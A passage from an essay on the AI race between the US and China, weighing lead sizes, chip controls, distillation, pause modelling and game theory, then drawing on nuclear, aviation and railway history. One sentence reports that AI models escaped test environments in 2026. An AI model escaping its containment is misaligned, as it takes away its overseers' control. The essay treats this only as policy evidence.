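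Such comparisons probably understate the American lead, because they leave out models that companies use internally but have not released. Benchmarks can also make a model look better than it is at practical work. But even a year's lead would be short compared with the time many people think alignment needs.

The gap in hardware is much wider. An analysis Anthropic cited in May 2026 put the total computing power of Huawei's chips at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies also have less money. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $4.4 billion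 a quarter. Anthropic spent more than twice that quarterly amount on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

#### How China stays close

Chinese models are only months behind, which is odd if hardware matters so much. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and copying American models. They can copy a model without stealing it by asking it millions of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping these competitors out, and efficient methods invented in China may also explain some of their progress, but copying would help explain how they keep up with so few chips.

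The case for racing is weaker if followers learn mainly by copying the leader's models, because a leader that slows down then slows its followers too. Gan (2026) reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The rival would presumably slow down because it has less hardware and would have nothing new to copy.

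A country can also lengthen its lead without developing AI faster, by protecting its models and restricting access to chips. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

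#### How much time a lead can buy

A lead of eight months allows at most eight months of extra safety work if the rival keeps going at the same speed. The leader can stop for eight months or work at half speed for 16. Either way, it ends up eight months behind its original schedule and level with the rival.

Amodei wants an extra year or two. The current lead over China is shorter than that, but Anthropic hopes tighter controls could extend it to 12–24 months, according to The Decoder. The company's position is therefore consistent, but it depends on controls working much better than they have so far.

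Leading American companies are closer to one another than to China, so one that stopped alone for six months could fall behind several competitors. But American law covers them all, so their closeness is a good reason for a company to want regulation and a much weaker reason for the country to race.

### Whether China is racing

AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote this finding, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

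A self-interested argument can still be true, so China's behaviour is better evidence than the motives of those making the argument. According to Brookings, China's national programmes, such as the "AI Plus" initiative, focus on applying AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling powerful chips to China, which would be strange if it thought it was in a race for survival.

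This evidence has limits. A secret project might leave few public traces, and Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A country that did not care about AGI in 2024 might change its mind after seeing what AI could do in 2026.

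If the United States halted development for three years while Chinese companies kept improving their products as usual, China might reach AGI first without ever having made that its goal. A long American halt is therefore risky even if China isn't racing, as long as its developers keep going. This doesn't mean the United States must go as fast as it can, because a rival that isn't hurrying leaves more room to slow down.

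China is only the most obvious rival. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have afforded to train a leading model in 2026. But better algorithms will probably reduce the hardware needed, so a country that paused for long enough would have to worry about many more rivals.

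### Whether the rivals are less careful

The example above assumed a 50% risk from the rival's system and a 30% risk from the developer's own. Nobody has measured either figure for real developers, and the public record does not clearly show that Chinese developers are more reckless than American ones. The most serious known escapes from test environments in 2026 involved American models. But the American companies disclosed what happened and let outsiders investigate, and a similar Chinese incident might have stayed secret.

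Chinese officials at least say they want to keep AI under control. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 article in *Nature* on China's plan to lead the world in regulating AI. Such statements are easy to make, but they are plausible because a government so determined to stay in power has a strong reason to avoid building something that could replace it.

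American officials have not consistently put safety first either. In early 2025, the Trump administration cut most federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. By the end of 2026, it had become more willing to discuss guardrails but still opposed robust regulation.

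The worry about misuse is better founded, because China is an authoritarian state and superintelligence could make surveillance and repression far more effective. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable. They add, citing *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. This danger makes an American victory less valuable, but someone who thinks American courts and elections would provide even modest protection could still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one.

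### Whether a lead would make AGI safer

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to notice when the danger has become serious and then give up part of its lead. OpenAI's record is discouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report in *Fortune* that the team never got its full share. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a better example, but six weeks is far less time than Amodei thinks alignment needs.

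#### Gan's 12 months

Even a leader that spent its whole lead on safety might need more time. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the hazard below a fixed level and to stay ahead of a rival. The scenario uses the 18-month takeoff period and 75% chance of catastrophe from Gan's model of racing developers. The regulator wants to keep the combined hazard from three companies below about 5% a month and allows a delay of at most 12 months, the time the rival would need to catch up.

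Suppose a developer pauses at the start and moves the computing power it uses for capability research to safety, then returns to its old rate of progress and its usual small safety budget. In Gan's main scenario, the pause must last 17.2 months to keep the later hazard below the limit, which is longer than the lead allows.

In a more pessimistic version, half of what researchers learn from the earliest models no longer applies to the final ones, and the pause must last 35.5 months. As models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, but a developer that pauses at the start does most of its safety work before that happens.

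A 12-month pause can miss a strict monthly limit and still prevent most of the expected harm. In the pessimistic version, pausing for the first 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 30%. Pausing for 12 months from month nine would cut it to 27%, because the research would be more productive by then and less of the knowledge would fade.

Gan also finds a plan that meets both promises in the main scenario:

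1. For 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research.
2. Its computing power quadruples during that year. It can then improve capability at the original speed using an eighth of its computing power, when it would previously have needed half.
3. It uses everything else for safety until the takeoff period ends, 18 months later.

This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at exactly 69% the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company could pay for so much new hardware without sales. A cheaper plan is to work only on safety for 7.5 months and keep some computing power for customers afterwards. It also leaves an 8% risk, but only if safety research is fully as productive as Gan assumes.

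If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both commitments, and nobody knows how productive it actually is. Most of the numbers depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline, so the model can't show how the rival would respond to a pause.

### How racing changes the rival's behaviour

So far the rival's speed and safety have not depended on what the leader does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is the argument's main mistake. They set out the reasoning of people who favour racing with these payoffs for two countries:

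| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| We hold back | 3 each | 0 for us, 4 for the rival |
| We race | 4 for us, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. But the payoffs leave out much of the danger to the winner. Suppose this danger reduces the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1. If its rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too, which is worth 3, than by racing, which is worth 2. If its rival races, racing is still better, because it is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0.

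In that situation, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so starting to race could turn a cautious rival into a competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense if the rival were certain to race anyway. They think such certainty is unlikely, and they think cooperation or careful deterrence could influence the rival's choice.

In the earlier arithmetic, if the developer slowed down so much that its chance of arriving first fell to 30%, and the rival's system carried a 50% risk, the total risk was 39.5%, which was worse than racing. If the rival feels less pressure and the risk from its system falls below about 39%, slowing down becomes better than racing.

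People who favour racing can answer that restraint may not reassure anyone. China might see an American slowdown as a chance to catch up, and it might also distrust American motives. When Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, he also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China. China's commerce ministry dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Restricting chip sales would give the United States time to slow down, but it also makes the country look as though it is trying to win. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

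#### The danger of winning

A country about to lose the race might go to war instead. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and then either pressure China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it with acceptable losses. Rendall and colleagues think this would be very difficult, since China has nuclear weapons. A conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also become more likely.

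They also give reasons why an attack might not happen. Officials may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, cyberattacks might fail to destroy a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. But governments have taken such risks before, and an attack would become more tempting if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

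People who want to race face a dilemma. If AGI would bring world domination, a rival has a strong reason to prevent anyone else from getting it. If it would not, coming second is less terrible and there is less reason to hurry. Their best answer is that AGI could be valuable without being decisive, for example by giving a country a large economic and military advantage that its rivals could still resist. A country might then reasonably want to be first, but a high risk of catastrophe would be harder to justify.

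#### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark goes further and calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because he thinks developers will probably learn to build it before they learn to control it. In the terms used earlier, he expects both R and T to be close to 100%, which would leave the careful developer with almost no safety advantage.

Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control, as fast as they like, and ban AGI until its makers can give numerical guarantees of safety. Regulators already ask for such figures in other industries. To be approved, a jet engine, for example, must currently have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark thinks each country would adopt these rules out of self-interest, just as countries regulate medicines without waiting for others. The United States and China could then jointly pressure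 everyone else.

His proposal depends on governments agreeing with him about the danger. A government that put the risk at 10% might keep developing AGI, particularly if it thought its rival had stopped. The line between tools and AGI has also become harder to draw since 2024, because the same general-purpose agents now do useful office work and hack computers. One reader of the essay objected that the way to avoid disaster is to reach an agreement, which is different from refusing to take part.

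#### Helping the rival to be safe

A developer can also reduce the risk from its rival's system by sharing what it knows about alignment. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish solutions. Similarly, Tegmark thinks companies that claim to have a secret plan for controlling AGI must be lying, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control.

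In the original example, slowing down was a mistake if it left the developer with only a 30% chance of arriving first. If shared research also cut the risk from the rival's system from 50% to 30%, the total risk would be 25.5%, the same as if the developer had kept a 70% chance of winning. But some alignment research also makes AI more useful, so publishing it could help the rival go faster as well as more safely. A developer would have to choose what to share, and methods for testing a system or monitoring its behaviour would probably be safer to share than better ways of training one.

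## What historians say about weapons races

Fear of a dangerous rival also drove the nuclear arms race, and historians can now compare what leaders believed about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. The rival was largely imaginary in some cases, but in others it was real and might have kept going even if the other side had held back.

### The German atomic bomb

In 1939 British and American physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had stayed in Germany. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years, and President Roosevelt approved American work on one that October.

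Germany had effectively given up on building an atomic bomb by the summer of 1942. According to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018), the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg that year what a bomb would require. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious. The German project probably employed about 1,000 people in all, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

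Historians disagree about why Germany did so little. Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb and hid it. Others think he never worked out how much uranium a bomb needed. Holloway describes a middle position, that Heisenberg wasn't eager to build a bomb and so never tried to find out. If the cause was a mistake in physics, a colleague could have corrected it, and the Allies' fear of a German bomb was better founded than it now looks.

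By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that Germany was making much progress toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944, eight months before the first American bomb test, American investigators found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg that made them confident that it wasn't.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer applied, but almost everyone else stayed. In June 1945 scientists in Chicago warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped alert Roosevelt to the danger of a German bomb, petitioned against using the bomb unless Japan had first rejected published surrender terms. About 70 scientists signed the petition.

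By then the project had other purposes. Gar Alperovitz emphasises American leaders' wish to impress the Soviet Union, while Barton Bernstein thinks they would have used the bomb anyway to end the war with Japan and saw its effect on Moscow as a bonus.

The bomb also turned a small Soviet project into an enormous one. Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the Soviet project was about the size of the German one, or smaller. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme and told its scientific director to spare no expense. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium. But the Soviet Union had good physicists, had received the British committee's findings through a spy in 1941 and had set up its own project in 1942. American restraint would probably have delayed a Soviet bomb without preventing it.

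McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that "false fear" of Hitler's work had spurred Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable in 1941, because nobody could rule out a German bomb and ignoring one could have been disastrous. It is harder to defend the Allies for not seriously reconsidering the project once they knew the truth, though people who think the bomb shortened the war with Japan would say continuing was right.

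### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most American atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviets would need four or five years to catch up, and it took them four years and six weeks, according to the physicist York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Most officials were still surprised, and some wanted to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It uses a fission bomb to ignite a form of hydrogen, and adding more hydrogen makes the explosion bigger, with no upper limit.

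#### The arguments for and against

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to build a hydrogen bomb. These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build it.

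In 1949, six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They thought it could become a weapon of genocide, and that American work on it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

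The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to know that it worked. The committee also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not calling for a general slowdown.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. In its *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), Henry Smyth argued that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The case for keeping options open on AGI uses the same reasoning. Gordon Dean replied that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on its leaders. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control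 first.

The military chiefs told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three senior advisers for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they nodded, and he concluded that the United States had no choice but to go ahead.

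Very few people took part in this debate. Bundy notes that George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, although the case for restraint depended on that number. Truman also wanted to decide before a public debate could begin.

#### What holding back would have risked

Both countries soon had hydrogen bombs. The table includes two other large weapons, because they affect how close the race was.

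| Date | Country | Weapon | Explosive power |
|---|---|---|---:|
| November 1952 | United States | First true hydrogen bomb, too bulky to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | Large atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Bomb that used some hydrogen fuel | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft | 15 megatons |
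| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few megatons |

Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who favoured the hydrogen bomb, later claimed that Truman had acted just in time. He thought that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test of 1953, it might never have had time to catch up. But the bomb the Soviets tested that year was less powerful than an atomic bomb the United States already had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the gap between comparable hydrogen bombs at three years, rather than the often-cited ten months. However, *The Soviet Response* points out that the Soviet bomb of 1953 was small enough to drop from an aircraft, unlike the first American hydrogen bomb.

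York, who had directed one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, worked out what might have happened if the United States had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had not. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its hydrogen bomb in November 1955, but its 1953 test alerts the Americans, who produce their own between September 1955 and April 1956. A lead of a few months for either side would have mattered little, because turning a successful test into a large stockpile took years.

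York thought it more likely that, without the American test of 1952, which showed that a much better design existed, the Soviet Union would not have succeeded until 1957 or 1958. He thought restraint had well under an even chance of leading to a lasting agreement, but that the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

Bundy accepts York's technical argument but disagrees with him about the politics. He thinks a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered severe political damage. In his view, Truman chose correctly between the two options before him but should have had a third, a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The ban would have built on Fermi and Rabi's idea and required no inspectors on Soviet soil. Nobody studied it, and neither government ever asked the other about an alternative.

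#### Whether Stalin would have held back too

Soviet records show that the United States had a real rival in developing the hydrogen bomb. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (Goncharov, 1997), by a Russian weapons scientist, traces Soviet interest to 1945, when spies sent details of American ideas. That December, a technical council heard a presentation on the bomb but ordered only some basic measurements. A small group began theoretical work in June 1946, three and a half years before Truman's decision to pursue the bomb. After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the government made the hydrogen bomb a high priority, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014).

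But Soviet leaders also overestimated their rival. In the late 1940s Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed hydrogen bomb design. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that they took it as proof that the Americans were working intensively on the bomb, and added a second team, which included Andrei Sakharov. The American work had a fairly low priority at the time, and calculations in 1950 showed that the leading design would not work. Each country therefore worked on the bomb partly because it feared the other's progress.

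Sakharov, who later became a prominent critic of the Soviet government, thought Stalin's government would have exploited American restraint. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that it would have seen any American renunciation as either a trick or stupidity. According to Amok Dispatch, Holloway also doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb* that Stalin would have reciprocated, citing Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

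This is strong evidence against relying on a good example. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because a Soviet test would have released the United States from its pledge. Stalin might have refused or cheated, but nobody made him the offer, so we cannot tell from the archives how he would have answered. He also died in March 1953, so even a few years' delay might have left the decision to leaders who were more interested in arms control.

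### The Castle Bravo test

In March 1954, the United States conducted the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15 (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*).

The fuel was a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Goncharov, and the rest was lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Neutrons with enough energy also split the lithium-7, which the designers had thought would do almost nothing. Each split produced more tritium and released another neutron, so the bomb burned much more fuel than they had planned.

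Radioactive fallout reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Nielsen writes that more than 1,000 people were seriously exposed to radiation and that the number of deaths is disputed.

Haste probably contributed to the accident but doesn't fully explain it. The United States began building a plant to produce highly enriched lithium-6 only in May 1952, and Goncharov writes that it barely had enough for the 1954 tests. With purer fuel, the mistake about lithium-7 would have mattered less. Physicists could also have measured the reaction in a laboratory, but a longer schedule would have helped only if someone had thought to do so. Waiting for better weather would have been simpler, but the commanders went ahead despite forecasters' warnings that the winds were becoming less favourable.

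Physicists had earlier asked whether a hydrogen bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy almost all life on Earth. In 1946 they correctly concluded that it would not. Excellent scientists still made a dangerous error about lithium, and it was lucky that the error was not in the calculation about the atmosphere.

Castle Bravo was also a warning shot. It turned many people against nuclear tests, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not ban tests in the atmosphere until 1963, nine years later. Even then, they kept testing underground and building more bombs.

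### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and that October a version of the same rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. By September 1961 they had cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had dozens.

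The analysts had reasoned mainly from what Soviet factories could produce, assuming that Moscow would build missiles as fast as it could. But the first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that the government chose to wait for a better one. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

Several groups benefited from the error. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Missile manufacturers won contracts, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election.

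The political scientist Jack Snyder, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, explains this pattern in *Myths of Empire* (1991). A few groups gain a great deal from an aggressive policy, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else, so the few have more reason to organise. They often have inside information that outsiders cannot check. They can also get a government to do more by supporting one another's projects than any of them could alone.

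Snyder's theory fits the missile gap well, but it doesn't show that the people who exaggerated were lying. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had an interest in their estimates, which happened to be closer to the truth. Historians still disagree about how much Kennedy believed his own claims. In 1960 he heard official briefings that cast doubt on the gap, but the intelligence was incomplete.

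President Eisenhower doubted the gap too, partly because of images from U-2 spy planes, but he didn't want to reveal how much the planes had photographed. Satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union from August 1960, and in October 1961 a senior defence official announced that the United States was well ahead.

By then Kennedy had sped up several missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its main land-based missile. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Some historians think the American announcement also made the world somewhat less safe, because it exposed Soviet weakness and gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

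### How the bomb became entrenched

Nuclear weapons outlasted all the fears that first led countries to build them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, 2026) gives two reasons.

People disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons while the weapons were still new. Many scientists and some politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had built their alliances and defence plans around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows how harmful it will be.

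The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, while making the next one far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, a president who serves for eight years faces a risk of about 4%, which may seem acceptable in return for deterring attacks. Over 200 years, the risk is 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Rendall notes in his summary of the article that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems.

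Historians disagree about whether nuclear weapons have made the world safer. John Lewis Gaddis thinks they are partly why the great powers haven't fought each other since 1945, whereas John Mueller thinks those powers would probably have avoided war without them. Rendall's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a weapon can prevent several wars and still do more harm than good if it eventually destroys civilisation.

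Rendall thinks AI might become entrenched in a similar way. He argues that alignment may be a long, untidy process and that a system might not stay aligned, so building an aligned superintelligence might not end the danger in the way many people hope. If each new model brought large profits and only a small extra risk, there might never be an obvious time to stop.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

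The nuclear cases show that fear of a rival is a poor guide to what the rival is doing. Americans overestimated Germany's bomb project and the Soviet missile force, but many underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Some alarming claims about a competitor may therefore be accurate, including some of today's claims about China. Governments judged their rivals more accurately when they could check, as the United States eventually could with satellites.

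A rival's progress is harder to check in AI than in nuclear weapons, because satellite photos of a data centre don't show what its models can do. Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied on the fact that nobody could finish a hydrogen bomb without a huge explosion. A company can develop and use a dangerous model without any such signal, so a mistaken belief about an AI rival could last longer than belief in the missile gap did. An agreement would probably have to rely on counting chips or letting inspectors in, and Stalin would never have accepted inspectors.

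Governments also controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Truman could order the development of the hydrogen bomb in seven minutes, and he could have stopped it almost as easily. Nobody has that much control over AI, because it is being developed by several private companies with investors and customers to satisfy. One advantage today is that outsiders know far more about AI than the public knew about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and they have had years to argue about it.

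The hydrogen bomb had no commercial market, and Oppenheimer's committee noted that it had no known or foreseeable civilian use, so giving it up would not have deprived anyone of a medicine or a useful product. AI companies, by contrast, would lose revenue by holding back, and the public might lose benefits, which makes restraint harder. Commercial use could also entrench AI faster than the bomb, because millions of businesses would come to depend on it.

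The most important difference may be how dangerous it is to come second. York argued for restraint on the assumption that the United States could safely fall a few months behind, because it had plenty of atomic bombs and its rival would need years to build a large stockpile of hydrogen bombs. Developers could run many thousands of copies of an AGI as soon as they finished training it, so his argument would apply to AI only if rivals who fell behind could still defend themselves while they caught up.

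## What historians say about commercial booms and early safety pauses

The history of airliners, railways and medicines is a better guide than that of nuclear weapons to what happens when companies sell a new technology before anyone fully understands it, because nuclear weapons never had to attract customers. Researchers in biology set a different precedent when they agreed to stop before there had been an accident.

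### The first jet airliner

The British aircraft maker de Havilland began designing the Comet jet airliner in September 1946. The government and BOAC, the state airline, ordered it the following January, two and a half years before a prototype flew. In *Cold War at 30,000 Feet* (2007), the historian Jeffrey Engel describes how British governments hoped jets would break America's hold on the airliner market. On 2 May 1952, the Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service.

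Exactly a year later, a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and investigators blamed the weather. Another broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35, and a third near Naples on 8 April, killing 21. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) traces the Elba crash to metal fatigue. Each flight stretches a pressurised cabin slightly, and after enough flights the metal can crack.

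British rules required a cabin to survive a third more than its working pressure without damage, and de Havilland tested the Comet's to double the working pressure. Engineers and regulators believed that a cabin that passed such a test would not fail from fatigue. They began to doubt this only in mid-1952, when the Comet was already in service. In 1953 de Havilland therefore pressurised a section of cabin repeatedly. It lasted 18,000 cycles, more than the roughly 10,000 flights the company expected a Comet to make.

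The test was misleading because engineers had already put the same section through the double-pressure test. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the earlier test had made the metal at the corners of the windows, where the stress was greatest, more resistant to fatigue than the metal in an ordinary Comet.

| Cabin | Flights or test cycles before it failed |
|---|---:|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | 18,000 |
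| Complete Comet tested in a water tank, 1954 | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier test might have lengthened the section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left plenty of margin. Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, found this reasonable given what engineers knew and did not blame the company. Testing a fresh cabin would probably have revealed the fault in 1953, and British rules have required such a test since 1956.

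#### The flights after Elba

The response to the Elba crash shows haste more clearly. BOAC grounded its Comets, and a committee that thought fire the most likely cause ordered dozens of precautions, none of which addressed metal fatigue in the cabin. The government's safety advisers admitted that nobody had found the cause but saw no reason to restrict the aircraft. Flights resumed on 23 March, and another Comet crashed near Naples 16 days later.

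On 18 April Arnold Hall, who ran the government's aircraft research establishment, ordered a test of a complete cabin in a water tank. The cabin failed in late June, about ten weeks later. The pause after the Elba crash had also lasted about ten weeks, but engineers spent it investigating the wrong causes. If somebody had ordered the tank test at the start of that pause, they might have found the fault before the Naples flight. However, they had less reason to suspect the cabin after one crash than after two, and the 1953 test seemed to have ruled it out.

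#### How Boeing took the market

The Comet did not carry airline passengers again for four years. The American Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 came to dominate the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. De Havilland built 114 Comets of all types, while Boeing built 1,010 aircraft in the 707 family. Boeing designed the 707's cabin so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load.

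De Havilland might have lost to Boeing even if the Comet had never crashed. Boeing decided to build a jet prototype in 1952, before any of the crashes, and the 707 carried far more passengers than the Comet. In October 1958, the Comet 4 entered transatlantic service three weeks before the 707, but airlines still preferred the bigger aircraft, so de Havilland gained little lasting advantage from being first.

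### The railway mania

In the 1840s British investors paid for a national railway network and lost much of their money. Parliament authorised 805 miles of new line in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Investors pledged more than £200 million, about four times the government's annual budget, according to lists analysed in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). They never had to pay the full amount, because many schemes failed.

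The mathematician Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investors implicitly expected railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between August 1845 and April 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares that fell from a peak of £120 to £20 by the end of 1849.

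Odlyzko thinks investors could have seen this coming with simple arithmetic, since £60 million was more than a tenth of national income. He blames their mistake partly on the success of the 1830s railway mania, the single case from which investors in the 1840s were learning. In *This time is different* (2010), he describes that earlier mania as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Sceptics had been wrong about it, and traffic forecasts for the new lines had been remarkably accurate.

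#### Fools or believers

Campbell and Turner find that merchants supplied about 31% of the money in the railway mania, while women and clergymen supplied very little, contrary to the popular story that insiders fleeced widows and clergymen. Railway insiders invested heavily and did no better than other experienced investors. Promoters of new lines were even more likely than others to back railways that did badly in the long run. They may have had other reasons to invest, but many probably believed their own prospectuses.

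Historians disagree about whether this was irrational. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors predicted dividends well in the short term but not further ahead, and acted sensibly on their expectations. Odlyzko thinks they ignored freely available evidence. On either account, experienced people with their own money at stake misjudged the future together, so AI executives' and investors' willingness to risk fortunes doesn't show that they have judged it correctly.

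The railways remained in use after the losses, and Odlyzko writes that it is easy to argue that the mania of the 1840s benefited the British economy as a whole. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022) describes another boom that added about as much track. By the early 1920s, Britain had about 24,000 miles of railway. Enthusiasts were right about the technology, but they had expected a network of roughly that size by 1850, about 70 years too early.

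#### Safety before regulation

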